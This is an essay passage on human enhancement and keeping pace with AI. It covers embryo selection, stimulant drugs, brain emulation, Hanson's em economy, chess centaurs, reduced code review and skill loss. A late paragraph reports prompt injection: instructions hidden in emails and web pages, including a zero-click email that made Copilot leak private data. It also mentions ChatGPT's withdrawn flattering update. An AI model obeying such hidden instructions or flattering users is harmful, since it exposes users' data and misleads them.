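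| Score | Accuracy | Gain from best of 5 | Gain from best of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Bostrom's ideal case | 0.71 | 8.7 | 11.5 |
| Published scores, tested within families | 0.22 | 2.7 | 3.6 |
| Lin and Plomin's score, if it works equally well within families | 0.35 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| The company's score, as measured | 0.36 | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| The company's score, corrected for the short test | 0.45 | 5.5 | 7.3 |

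The accuracy in the ideal case is 0.71 because even a perfect reading of the genes would explain only about half the variance in IQ.

The company's correction is standard and makes sense, since parents care more about a child's ability than the result of a five-minute test. The bigger problem is that the company would not disclose how it built the score, and the journal that published the work warned that nobody could independently verify how much variance the score predicts. The score was also weaker for people without European ancestry, and only about two thirds as strong among African Americans.

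Despite their heated argument, supporters and critics give fairly similar estimates of the effect. The advocate's guide *How to Make Superbabies* estimates a gain of 3 to 7 IQ points from the service of Heliospect, the first company to sell selection specifically for enhancement. The critical analysis calculates that the best possible polygenic score of the current kind would give about 6 points with ten embryos. It also notes that one person's results on two tests a month apart differ by 8 points on average. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019) estimated a gain of about 2.5 points, but polygenic scores have improved since then. For comparison, the reading-group summary *SRG 4* recounts that average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade for much of the twentieth century without genetic selection.

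IVF patients rarely get the full gain from embryo selection. The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, notes that a typical patient has about five embryos, and the best may not survive freezing or implant. With the best polygenic score available in 2016, choosing among ten healthy embryos would have added about 3 IQ points. When Gwern accounted for embryo losses in two real groups of patients, the gain fell below 1 point.

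Doctors also worry about harm. Susan Klugman, a former president of the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics, told Michigan Public (2026) that embryo scores are "not yet ready for prime time", especially for IQ. Parents who choose a desired trait might unknowingly choose a disease along with it. The company checked for such side effects and found that people with higher intelligence scores mostly had better health and fewer psychological problems. That is reassuring, but those people were conceived in the ordinary way, and nobody has yet followed selected children into adulthood. According to Live Science (2026), scientists have not agreed how accurate a score must be before clinics use it, and companies are under little obligation to reveal the studies behind their products.

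A 7-point gain in average IQ would matter most at the top of the range. If the spread stayed the same, about four times as many people would have an IQ above 145. Among 10,000 selected children from average families, that means about 57 such people instead of 14. Countries already have far larger numbers of very able people, so embryo selection would make a difference to AI research only if it became common or much more powerful.

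### Stronger genetic methods

More embryos would help somewhat. If biologists could turn skin cells into eggs, parents might choose among hundreds of embryos. Selecting from 500 at the company's corrected accuracy would give a gain of about 14 points.

Repeated selection would help much more. In iterated embryo selection, as Shulman and Bostrom describe it, scientists would score embryos, turn stem cells from the best ones into sperm and eggs within about six months, combine these to make new embryos, and repeat the process. Five rounds would take two and a half years, whereas five human generations take more than a century. If each round added 10 points, five rounds would add 50, although the gains would shrink as the useful variation ran out.

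No one can yet do iterated embryo selection with human cells. In 2016 Japanese researchers bred mice from eggs grown from stem cells, but human eggs have proved much harder to make. *Iterated embryo selection*, a reference article, calls making sperm and eggs the main obstacle. Scientists would also need many donors to avoid inbreeding, so the children could be more closely related to one another than to the parents who raised them. The genetic scores used to select embryos might also fail far outside the normal range, because researchers develop them on people within it.

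Editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. Gwern's *Embryo Editing* (2016) points out that this needs only one embryo, and that a failed pregnancy doesn't waste the best of a small batch. But scientists can't tell from a polygenic score which variants to edit. Many of the variants in a score have no effect themselves, so editing them would achieve nothing. They help with prediction because people tend to inherit them together with a nearby variant that does have an effect.

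Even the right edits would each do very little. If one edit added a fifth of a point, an embryo would need fifty successful edits to gain ten points, and every cut could damage the DNA somewhere else. He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who announced the first gene-edited babies in 2018, targeted a single gene. Jonathan Anomaly of Herasight, a company that sells embryo screening, said in SynBioBeta's *Herasight Develops Genetic Tests for Embryos That Can Reduce Disease* that editing many places at once "may be quite a few years away". His company benefits if parents prefer selection, but most geneticists would probably agree with him.

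### Enhancing people who are already alive

A child conceived in 2027 would turn 20 around 2048 and finish a research degree several years later. If either of the Metaculus forecasts for AGI, 2028 and 2032, is roughly right, children born from today's selected embryos will be in nursery or primary school when AGI arrives. If iterated selection became available in 2037, the first children born through it would arrive around 2040 and reach adulthood around 2060.

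Editing the brains of adults would avoid the wait. Some enthusiasts propose using harmless viruses or tiny fatty particles to carry gene editors into neurons. But an embryo starts as one cell, while an adult brain has about 86 billion neurons. The editors would have to make many correct changes in a large share of them without provoking the immune system or causing cancer. Many genes that affect intelligence probably do so while the brain is forming, so even correct changes to them in an adult might have no effect. Experiments on animals could test how much of the benefit is still available in adulthood. Nobody has made a healthy adult noticeably more intelligent in this way.

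Drugs are the one biological enhancement that healthy adults can take today. In 2020 Carl Roberts and colleagues pooled the results of placebo-controlled experiments on healthy adults. Methylphenidate, a drug for attention deficit disorder, improved mental test scores by about 0.21 standard deviations. Modafinil, a drug for people who fall asleep involuntarily, improved them by 0.12, and amphetamine had no clear effect. On an IQ scale, 0.21 standard deviations would be about 3 points, although most of the tests measured narrower skills such as memory and attention.

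In 2023 Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave 40 healthy volunteers these three drugs and a placebo on different occasions. The volunteers had to fill an imaginary knapsack with the most valuable set of items that stayed within a weight limit. On the drugs they worked harder and tried more combinations, but they chose the combinations less well. People who did well on the placebo tended to do worse on the drugs. These are small studies of single doses, and a tired programmer might still get more done on modafinil. But they give strong reason to doubt that such drugs improve the difficult thinking that keeping up with AI would require.

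### Smarter people during a halt

Biological enhancement is too slow to compete with AI if AI development continues at its present pace. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares agree, but favour using it during the halt to AI development they want governments to impose. They believe humanity will get only one real attempt at building a safe superintelligence, because one with the wrong goals would not let anyone correct the mistake. Researchers would therefore have to recognize that a promising plan would fail before trying it, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt today's researchers can do.

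This plan requires much less enhancement than the competition argument does. Nobody has to think as fast as a machine, because there is no superintelligent machine to compete with during the halt. The researchers only need to be smart enough to solve one very hard problem, with decades to work on it.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a researcher who promotes human intelligence amplification (HIA), also thinks that smarter people would reduce the danger from AI. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), he invites counterarguments and says he might talk himself out of working on HIA. He favours genetic methods on embryos because he thinks they are likely to work and because they could also prevent disease, but he concedes that they help only future children. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he admits that the evidence for comparing these methods with others is thin, and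 he repeatedly describes the numbers in his summary table as made up.

One reader who had studied the subject intensely before switching to AI safety replied to the overview that there isn't enough time for even a single generation. Benson-Tilsen's answer to this kind of objection is that nobody knows when dangerous AI will arrive, and if it is 40 or 50 years away, getting the technology ten years earlier could matter a great deal.

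His answer supports funding work on embryos as insurance. If there is a one in five chance that superintelligence does not arrive before 2060, because it is hard to build or because governments prevent it, the work could help in that one case out of five. That may well justify some funding, since the cost is small compared with what is at stake. But the work would not protect people in the other four cases, and a halt is the only part of the plan that addresses those.

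The halt would also have to be very long. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 lasted weeks, and the open letter of 2023 asked for six months. Governments would need to hold AI back for 25 years to produce even one generation of adult researchers from embryos selected today, and for longer if the plan depends on iterated selection. They would have to keep the agreement through many elections and economic crises, while computers improved and a forbidden project became cheaper to run. A method that worked in adults would make the plan far more realistic, which is a good reason to research such methods even though they look less promising today.

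Smarter people could also speed up AI development. Making AI safe takes much the same abilities as building it, and companies pay very well for building it. More able researchers could also find ways to train AI with less computing power. That would threaten the halt, because large computing centres are among the few things inspectors can easily find.

Benson-Tilsen and others can reply that very intelligent people are more likely to see the danger and stay away. The history of AI only weakly supports this, since many of the people who warned earliest about superintelligence went on to found or join the companies now racing to build it. Children selected today would mostly grow up too late to speed AI up or make it safe unless there were a halt to AI development. In that case, how much of their talent went into dangerous work would depend on the law. The value of amplification therefore depends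 less on how intelligent the children are than on whether governments can enforce the rules.

### The steps of brain emulation

Emulation might avoid the long childhood, since the copy of an experienced scientist would start with her training. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out what it would take to build one. Their version of scan-and-copy has four steps:

1. Scan the preserved and sliced brain at a resolution of a few billionths of a metre.
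2. Reconstruct the wiring. Software traces every neuron from slice to slice and finds the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another.
3. Build the model, estimating the strength of each synapse from its size, shape and chemistry.
4. Run it, along with a simulated body and surroundings that supply sensations and respond to movements.

The plan depends on Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption that simulating a brain at some level of detail will reproduce everything that matters above that level, so a modeller can ignore whatever lies below. For example, someone simulating a calculator can copy its logic circuits without tracking every electron. But no engineer designed the brain to keep its levels separate, so we can't be sure where the right level is, or that it is high enough to be practical.

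The required computing power depends heavily on how much detail the emulation must include. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second if each neuron can be a simple unit that sends spikes. The figure rises to 10<sup>22</sup> if the model must follow the electrical behaviour of each neuron's branches, and to 10<sup>25</sup> if it must also include the chemistry inside cells. The fastest supercomputers passed the lowest figure in 2022 but remain thousands of times too slow for the middle one. All three figures are higher than those from Moravec and Kurzweil, who estimated the power needed to do a brain's work by any efficient method, not to copy a particular brain.

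### How far emulation has come

Researchers have made progress on scanning and reconstruction. Biologists mapped the 302 neurons of a tiny worm, *C. elegans*, in 1986. In 2024 the FlyWire collaboration published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. In April 2025 the MICrONS project released a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, containing about half a billion synapses, along with recordings of activity in tens of thousands of its neurons, made while the mouse was alive. In October 2025 researchers released a map of a male fly's whole central nervous system, including the nerve cord that connects the brain to the legs and wings.

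A human brain has some 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. People spent about 33 years of working time correcting the software's mistakes in the FlyWire map. At that rate, a human brain would need about 20 million years of work, so almost all the checking would have to be automated. The data would also be enormous. Images of one cubic millimetre of human brain fill about 1.4 million gigabytes, and a whole brain has more than a million times that volume.

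Money and AI could plausibly solve these problems of scale. The modelling step is more worrying. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fly's wiring diagram into a working simulation. When they activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar, the model correctly predicted which other neurons make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. That is impressive for a model in which every neuron follows the same simple equations. But the model doesn't learn, and the researchers didn't try to reproduce anything that a particular fly had learned.

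If a scan recorded a person's wiring correctly but got the strengths of the synapses wrong, the upload might work as a human brain but lack that person's memories. Scientists have had the wiring diagram of the worm C. elegans for forty years and still can't reproduce its full behaviour in a computer. The diagram doesn't give the strength of each connection, and it leaves out many of the chemical signals that pass between neurons without a direct connection.

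The field is also very small. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 even counting related work in neuroscience, hardware and software. Shiu, who led the work on the simulated fly, co-wrote the report. A modest amount of money could make a field this small several times larger, and that growth might bring quick results.

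Sandberg and Bostrom thought in 2008 that human brain emulation might become possible before the middle of the century if simulating the electrical behaviour of neurons was enough. That is still conceivable, but emulation now looks unlikely to arrive before AGI. Robin Hanson thought emulation could come first because it needs no theory of how a brain thinks, but AI developers have not needed one either. They have also had products to sell at every stage, while a partial brain emulation is of little use except to scientists. If AI speeds up the research enough to make emulation practical, very capable AI will already exist by then.

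### Hanson's economy of copied minds

Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) describes what might follow if emulation comes first. An "em" is an emulated person. His argument starts from the fact that software is cheap to copy. Once an excellent lawyer becomes an em, her employer can run a thousand copies of her, each with her skills. Today a shortage of good lawyers keeps their pay high, and training more takes years, but an employer could add em lawyers just by adding computers.

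Hanson expects competition to push wages down until they barely cover the cost of running a copy. If the hardware, power and cooling for an em lawyer cost one dollar an hour, an em who demands fifty will lose the job to one who accepts two, and in time to one who accepts little more than a dollar. Most people were in this situation before the industrial revolution, when population tended to grow until wages fell to the level of survival. Human populations take decades to grow, but the number of ems could grow as fast as factories can build computers.

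He expects most ems to be copies of a few hundred of the most productive humans, with a typical em running about a thousand times faster than a biological brain. Because the economy could make new workers as easily as new machines, he thinks it might double every month or so, which would make it about 4,000 times larger in a year.

People who are not copied could not live on wages in such an economy. An unenhanced lawyer would have to compete with someone who is as good as the best lawyer alive and works a thousand times faster for a dollar an hour. Hanson expects people to live off their investments instead. If savings grew as fast as the economy, $1,000 would become about $4 million within a year. Someone with no savings would depend on family, charity or the state. Hanson therefore advises people to own assets or buy insurance before the change arrives.

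Being copied would not help the biological lawyer much either. She would still be slow, and her copies would earn only enough to keep running. She would benefit only if she had kept a right to part of their income, or if she regarded the copies as herself, which is a question of personal identity rather than economics.

Governments might keep wages from falling so far by limiting copying or setting a minimum wage for ems, and a world that enforced such laws would be much less harsh. But any country that allowed free copying could grow far faster than its neighbours. Hanson's forecast therefore relies on the same argument about competition that is made about AI, with copied people in place of AI, and international agreements could weaken both arguments by limiting that competition.

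A comfortable retirement also depends on ems respecting human property. Hanson thinks they would, because they would use the same courts and banks to protect their own savings, and stealing from one group would alarm the others. Working people today mostly leave pensioners' savings alone, though pensioners can vote and have children who care about them. The difference in speed makes the comparison much less comforting. An em running a thousand times faster than we do would experience a thousand years for each of ours, so a retired human who hoped to live another thirty years would need property laws to last through 30,000 years of em politics.

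If AGI comes before emulation, as now seems more likely, the same reasoning applies to the ems. Companies can already run as many copies of an AI agent as their hardware allows. An emulation that had to simulate every neuron of a human brain would probably cost far more to run than an AI designed for the job, so an uploaded lawyer could be priced out of work just like a lawyer who never uploaded.

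## Does a person working with AI stay useful and in control?

Some people hope to keep up with AI by treating the AI systems they already have as part of their own thinking, rather than waiting for better implants. Altman had a similar idea when he counted a close friendship with a chatbot as a merge. The idea has support in philosophy, and researchers have measured how well people and machines work together.

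### Can a tool be part of your mind?

Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The Extended Mind*, argued that thinking can happen partly outside the head. In Tetris, one of their examples, players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the button to rotate it on screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers say we would call it thinking if an implant did the rotating, so it seems arbitrary not to call pressing the button thinking just because the button is outside the skull.

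They then extended the argument to beliefs, a step that the philosopher Brie Gertler considers more contentious. Inga wants to visit a museum and remembers that it is on 53rd Street. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries. Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she called it to mind. Clark and Chalmers think Otto believed it too, before he opened the notebook, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her. They point to four features of the case:

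1. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He automatically accepts what he finds there.
4. He consciously accepted the information in the past, and wrote it down for that reason.

They were unsure whether the fourth is necessary, since people might pick up some beliefs without noticing.

An AI assistant on a phone can easily meet the first two conditions, but it usually fails the fourth because its answers are new to the user. The third condition, automatic acceptance, is the biggest problem for anyone who hopes to stay in control. Otto can safely trust his notebook because he wrote it. A person who automatically accepts what an AI system tells them has given up their main chance to catch its mistakes. Accepting its answers more automatically strengthens the case that the AI is part of their mind, but it also means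 they supervise it less.

Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a thing can be connected to a mind without being part of it. But even if Clark and Chalmers are right that a tool can be part of a mind, their argument concerns where the mind ends, not how capable it is, since Otto's notebook helps him find the museum equally well whether or not it is part of his mind.

### When does AI enhance its user?

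In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. A DeepMind employee placed AlphaGo's stones on the board. Nyholm (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Enhancement*, imagines a version in which the employee barely knows the game and hears the moves through a hidden earpiece. Onlookers would think he was the best player alive.

Nyholm considers two tests for whether AI has enhanced the man. The first requires only better results, which he gets. The second requires that he deserve some praise for what he does, and he fails it because following instructions took no special talent or effort. Nyholm finds the second test more convincing, and suggests that the man has gained a kind of artificial intelligence, in that he behaves as if he were cleverer than he is.

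Nyholm also reports the philosopher Karina Vold's view that the more independently an AI system works, the less sense it makes to call it an extension of its user's mind. Chalmers has raised the same doubt about ChatGPT. This is a problem for the hope of keeping pace, because companies are making AI more useful largely by making it more independent.

In *AI as IA*, Erler and Müller (2023) use "intellectual augmentation" for any technology that improves a person's decisions or mental performance. They count it as enhancement only if it changes how the person functions. A calculator augments us by doing the arithmetic for us, but it doesn't make us better at arithmetic. The same AI system could enhance a person or only augment her, depending on how she uses it. A judge may become better at her job if the system questions her about weak points in her reasoning, but not if it improves her ruling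 by writing it for her.

An employer who pays for results might not care about the difference, but DeepMind could have replaced the man with a robot arm and won the same games. To stay useful, a person has to add something that the AI lacks.

### Human and computer teams in chess

Chess gives the longest record of whether people add something when they work with computers. After years of playing against computers, the world champion Garry Kasparov proposed playing alongside them. In *The Chess Master and the Computer*, he recalls hoping this would produce the highest level of chess ever played.

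In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament let people and computers compete in any combination. Hydra, a powerful machine with specialized chess hardware, was eliminated before the quarter-finals (ChessBase, *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament*, 2005). Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers. Their ratings of 1685 and 1398 were far below master level, yet they beat teams of strong grandmasters (ChessBase, *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament*, 2005). Kasparov concluded that weak players could beat strong ones if they had a better way of working with their machines.

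Eight freestyle chess tournaments were held up to 2008. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024), in *Modeling the Centaur*, report that a team led by a human consistently came first, even though chess programs could already beat any human. The teams' advantage may have been smaller than their victories suggest. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* uses a program from 2013 to compare the teams' moves with those of computers playing alone in the same years. The teams produced 85 of the 100 performances that best matched the program's choices, but did slightly worse than the computers when judged by the size of their errors.

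Shoresh and Loewenstein then studied why a weaker partner can help. They paired Maia, a program that imitates strong amateurs, with Leela, a program that learned only by playing against itself. Whenever the two disagreed, a third program, the manager, chose between their moves. When the partners were about equally strong, Maia alone scored 40 percent against a fixed opponent and Leela alone scored 35 percent. A manager that had learned which partner's move to choose in which positions raised the team's score to 54 percent. A much stronger chess program reached only 50 percent as manager, probably because it evaluated each move as if it would play the rest of the game itself.

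The researchers next made Leela stronger in three stages, with tougher opponents at each. Both kinds of manager still helped at the first stage, but at the later ones neither did better than Leela playing alone. An idealized manager that could look ahead at how everyone would play still found a few valuable moves from Maia, by then a much weaker partner, but the practical managers could not tell when Maia's move was better.

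A person overruling a far stronger AI system has the same difficulty. In top correspondence chess, where players may consult computers for days, nearly every game is now a draw. In *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*, Collins quotes Kasparov's later view that people and machines were evenly matched for only "a tiny dot" on the timeline.

### From chess to ordinary work

In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did much better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. Adding AI usually helped when the person was better alone, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better. Teams did best at creating things such as text and images, although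 few of the experiments tested this.

Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) warn in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* that chess researchers risk mistaking evidence that AI improves a person's play for evidence that the person improves the AI's play. If an employer can run the AI without a worker, she stays useful only if she improves the AI's work.

Most of the systems in Vaccaro's analysis are now badly out of date, but some later results follow the same pattern. In a 2024 trial, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4 scored 76 percent, those who couldn't scored 74 percent, and GPT-4 alone scored about 90 percent. The doctors apparently did not know when to defer to it. But expert judgment still mattered in the test by Kirgis and colleagues, where researchers rejected both of the AI agents' results. Human help matters most where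 AI is still weak, so people have little assurance of staying useful as it improves.

### When people can't read it all

AI speeds up only part of a software developer's job, and trials have found mixed effects on how long the work takes. In early trials, developers finished set tasks 21 to 56 percent faster with AI. But in a 2025 trial by METR, 16 experienced programmers working on projects they knew well took 19 percent longer with it, although they believed it had sped them up. METR's follow-up pointed towards a speed-up with newer tools, but many developers were unwilling to work without AI, which made the comparison unreliable.

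Longer-term evidence comes from a software company whose technology chief asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally check before accepting). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests there. By April 2026 the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

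AI was probably responsible for much of this. Each developer's output rose after they started using AI, not when the order went out. Their code changes also got larger, so they weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact effect is uncertain. The researchers' cautious estimate is a 46 percent gain. Pull requests are also only a rough measure of useful work.

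The number of people checking the code grew much more slowly than the amount of code:

| | Before the order | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company's total pull requests | 1 | 3.1 times as many |
| People reviewing them | 1 | 1.5 times as many |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share with automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Humans approved about half of all pull requests without comment, both before and after. The company kept up mainly by having AI do the checking as well. He and colleagues found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, though this measure would miss many security flaws and problems that grow slowly. If the damage stays small or takes years to appear, managers have little reason to bring the human reviewers back.

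Other companies report similar strains. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data from the software vendor Faros AI, in which teams that used AI heavily merged 98 percent more pull requests but spent 91 percent longer reviewing them. At least one company, StrongDM, tells its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans," according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026).

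### Do people lose their skills?

People can check AI's work only if they keep the skills to judge it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics who had begun using AI to find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before the clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not a randomized trial, so something else may have caused the drop, but it is plausible that the doctors lost some vigilance within months.

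Experiments on learning give firmer evidence. In a study of nearly a thousand Turkish school students, Hamsa Bastani and colleagues let some practise mathematics with GPT-4. Those given a plain chatbot scored 48 percent higher in practice than students without one, but 17 percent lower in a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely removed the harm. In 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic asked 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with AI help averaged 50 percent on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others.

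Erler and Müller reply that losing a skill isn't always bad. They imagine Theodore, who lets a trusted adviser manage his retirement savings so he can spend his time on other things. It would be odd to criticize him for never mastering investment. They are more worried about someone who leaves every serious moral choice to AI and can only repeat its reasons. They prefer an AI adviser that uses questions to prompt people to think for themselves, much like the hints that protected the Turkish students.

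Theodore also doesn't need to understand investing, because other people do and can expose a bad adviser. If a whole profession stops practising its skills, nobody can expose bad advice. Employers could require regular work without AI, as airlines make pilots practise flying by hand, but they would lose some output.

### The bottleneck argument

As AI gets faster, keeping a person involved slows the work by a larger proportion. Suppose an AI agent takes ten hours to write a program and an engineer takes two hours to check it, so the job takes 12 hours. If the agent becomes ten times faster and the engineer does not, the job takes three hours, which is only four times faster.

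| Agent's time | Engineer's time | Total | How much faster without the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2 hours | 12 hours | 1.2 times |
| 1 hour | 2 hours | 3 hours | 3 times |
| 6 minutes | 2 hours | 2 hours 6 minutes | 21 times |

The engineer is as good as ever, but each of her decisions now delays much more work. The company could keep the agent busy with other jobs while she checks, but it would soon run out of engineers. One engineer could keep up with five agents at the original speed, but after the tenfold speed-up each agent needs two engineers.

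The benefit of checking also falls as the AI makes fewer mistakes. Suppose 5 percent of programs contain an error that would cost the company $10,000. An engineer who catches them all saves an average of $500 per program, so she is worth employing if her two hours cost $200. If the error rate drops to 0.5 percent, she saves only $50, and a company that keeps her is at a disadvantage to rivals that don't. If each error cost $1 million, her check would still save an average of $5,000 per program. We should expect companies to remove people from routine decisions first and from dangerous ones last. But a company counts only its own losses, so it may remove the checks too early when an error would mostly hurt other people.

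AI can speed up the engineer too, by testing the program and pointing her to the suspicious parts, but she then depends on the AI to identify those parts.

### Reasons to keep people anyway

People might keep a role because somebody has to decide what the work is for. An AI system may predict what a town's residents want from a new hospital, but the goals still come from the residents. This kind of judgment should remain valuable, though it may provide few jobs if one manager can set the goals for thousands of AI agents.

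Responsibility is another reason to keep a person involved. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* describes a dispute between those who see human review as the obstacle to AI's promised gains and those who want people to remain accountable at every step. Patients and customers may want someone they can sue, or who could lose a licence. But a person who approves a hundred changes a day without reading them takes the blame for decisions the machine has in effect made. Rules that require a human signature achieve little unless the signer has the time and skill to know when to refuse.

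Legitimacy is the most durable reason for keeping people in control, because it does not require them to outperform AI. A defendant may reasonably want a human judge even if a machine's verdicts are more consistent, and citizens may want lawmakers they can vote out. Computers play chess far better than people, yet professional players still have careers because the rules ban computers from human tournaments. A country could similarly reserve some decisions for people, but the rule has to bind all competitors, and no country can impose it on its rivals. Where such a rule holds, people keep control through law, and enhancement matters little.

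### Who controls the joined system?

A person who makes the final decision may still not control the advice behind it. Otto chooses every entry in his notebook. An AI user chooses the questions, but the company that runs the system decides how it answers and can change it overnight.

The company that makes an AI may have different interests from the person using it. Erler and Müller warn that a maker could design an AI adviser to steer people towards choices that profit the maker or its business partners. A maker can also influence users by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users and agree with them too readily. That August it removed GPT-4o, a model many people had grown attached to. After users complained, it restored the model for paying customers within days.

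Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If an AI system were part of its user's mind, an update could alter that mind, and a missed payment could remove part of it. Few people have knowingly agreed to this. Erler and Müller cite surveys in which more than 90 percent of internet users accepted terms of service they had not read.

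An intruder could take control too. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe an entry someone else had slipped into his notebook, and leave the question open. Either way, a false address would send him to the wrong street. Attackers can now do something similar to AI assistants by hiding instructions in the web pages and emails they read. In 2025 researchers showed that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak private data without the user clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed that flaw, but other attacks of this kind are still possible.

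A brain implant would make losing control more serious. Erler and Müller describe how hackers might steal brain data, take over a device that the person controls by thought, or change the signals going into the brain. Changed signals would be the hardest to detect, because the attacker would be influencing the same brain that the victim needs to notice the tampering. Erler and Müller recommend security standards, independent certification and legal liability for manufacturers. They also want AI advisers to explain their recommendations, but explanations protect only users who can still judge them.

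People could also run an openly available AI model on their own computers, where no company can change it without their permission. They would still have to guard against intruders, and would usually get a weaker system than the best commercial ones. A worker who needs the best AI to keep her job may have to accept its maker's control over it.

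## Is a person a pattern of information?

People who want to keep up with AI usually want to survive as themselves. In *Dualism Through Reductionism*, Moravec (1986) wrote that moving his mind into a computer would solve "the annoying certainty" that superintelligent machines will overtake us in every area. This would help him only if the mind in the computer were still his. Transhumanists who expect to survive such a transfer usually rely on patternism, the view that a person is a pattern of information and survives wherever that pattern continues.

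### What patternists believe

Moravec held that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and that everything else is "mere jelly". He called this view "pattern identity" and rejected "body identity", the view that a person is the particular stuff in a human body. Suppose a machine takes your body apart, sends a description of it to another city and rebuilds it there from new atoms. Moravec would say that you had travelled, whereas on the body identity view the machine would have killed you.

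In *Who am I?*, Kurzweil (2002) compares himself to the pattern that water makes as it rushes past rocks in a stream. The water changes every millisecond, but the pattern can last for years. In 2005 he wrote that he was "principally a pattern that persists in time". In the critical essay *On Cyberimmortality*, Drozdek (2015) quotes Kurzweil's earlier prediction that people would become "software, not hardware".

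A person's pattern changes too, because we learn and forget things every day. Patternists therefore have to require a chain of small changes rather than an exact match between you now and you next year. A woman of eighty may remember nothing from when she was five, but she remembers being fifty, at fifty she remembered being twenty, and at twenty she remembered being five. *The Transhumanist FAQ* adds that the earlier stages must help cause the later ones. If a computer produced your memories by coincidence, it would not have continued your life.

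Patternism combines two theories. The computational theory of mind holds that thinking is a kind of information processing, so the same mind could run on neurons or on silicon, much as the same program can run on different makes of computer. The psychological continuity theory, which goes back to John Locke in the seventeenth century, holds that a person continues to exist through links of memory, intention and character.

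Someone can accept either theory without the other. Someone who accepts only the computational theory can say that an upload has a mind but is a new person. Someone who accepts only psychological continuity can agree with the philosopher John Searle that running a program is never enough for conscious thought, in which case the upload would not be conscious. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, sets Searle's objection aside and assumes that uploads would be conscious and that the scan would miss nothing. These assumptions are generous, but they let us ask separately whether the upload is the same person.

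### Replaceable matter and artificial parts

Kurzweil's main argument for patternism is that our bodies keep replacing their matter. He says most of our cells turn over within weeks, and even neurons, which live much longer, replace their molecules in that time. If none of the particles that made him up a month ago remain, he argues, then he can't be those particles, and only the pattern has persisted.

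Kurzweil overstates how completely the body replaces its atoms. In 2006 Ratan Bhardwaj and colleagues dated the DNA in neurons from the adult human cortex, using carbon that nuclear weapons tests had released into the air, and found that the neurons were about as old as the person. Kurzweil could fairly reply that nobody would think they had died if the atoms in that DNA were replaced too.

The argument's more serious weakness is that it refutes only the view that a person is a fixed collection of atoms, which hardly anybody holds. An animal also replaces its atoms by eating and breathing, and it remains the same animal. So you might be an animal, rather than a pattern that could continue without the animal.

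The Brain Preservation Foundation's *Overcoming Objections to Brain Preservation* argues that when a cochlear implant joins a deaf person's nervous system, a very small part of that person's self begins to run as technology. The implant does the work of damaged cells in the inner ear by turning sound into electrical signals and sending them to the auditory nerve.

This is good evidence that nerve tissue can work with artificial parts, but weak evidence about identity, because the cells of the inner ear don't store memories or character. The experimental memory implants are more relevant, but they assisted a living hippocampus and didn't replace it.

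### Who has the experience?

Kurzweil distinguishes two meanings of "conscious". In *Kurzweil debate on consciousness* (2017), he says a machine has the first, "apparent consciousness", if it appears to be conscious, as it would have to in order to pass the Turing test. The second is subjective experience, such as what a toothache feels like to the person who has it.

Scientists can observe behaviour and brain activity, but Kurzweil thinks any detector for subjective experience would have philosophical assumptions built into it. He expects people to accept machines as conscious once the machines show the right emotional cues, but admits that this is a political and psychological forecast, which science could not verify. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel is at least as doubtful. He opens *AI and Consciousness* by stating in a heading that experts do not know, society will not know and "All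 Is Fog".

Even if an upload has experiences, we still need to know whose they are. The upload remembers your childhood, makes your jokes and insists that it is you. It would do all this whether you had woken up in the computer or a new person had woken up there with your memories. The information is the same in both cases, so no test of it can tell them apart.

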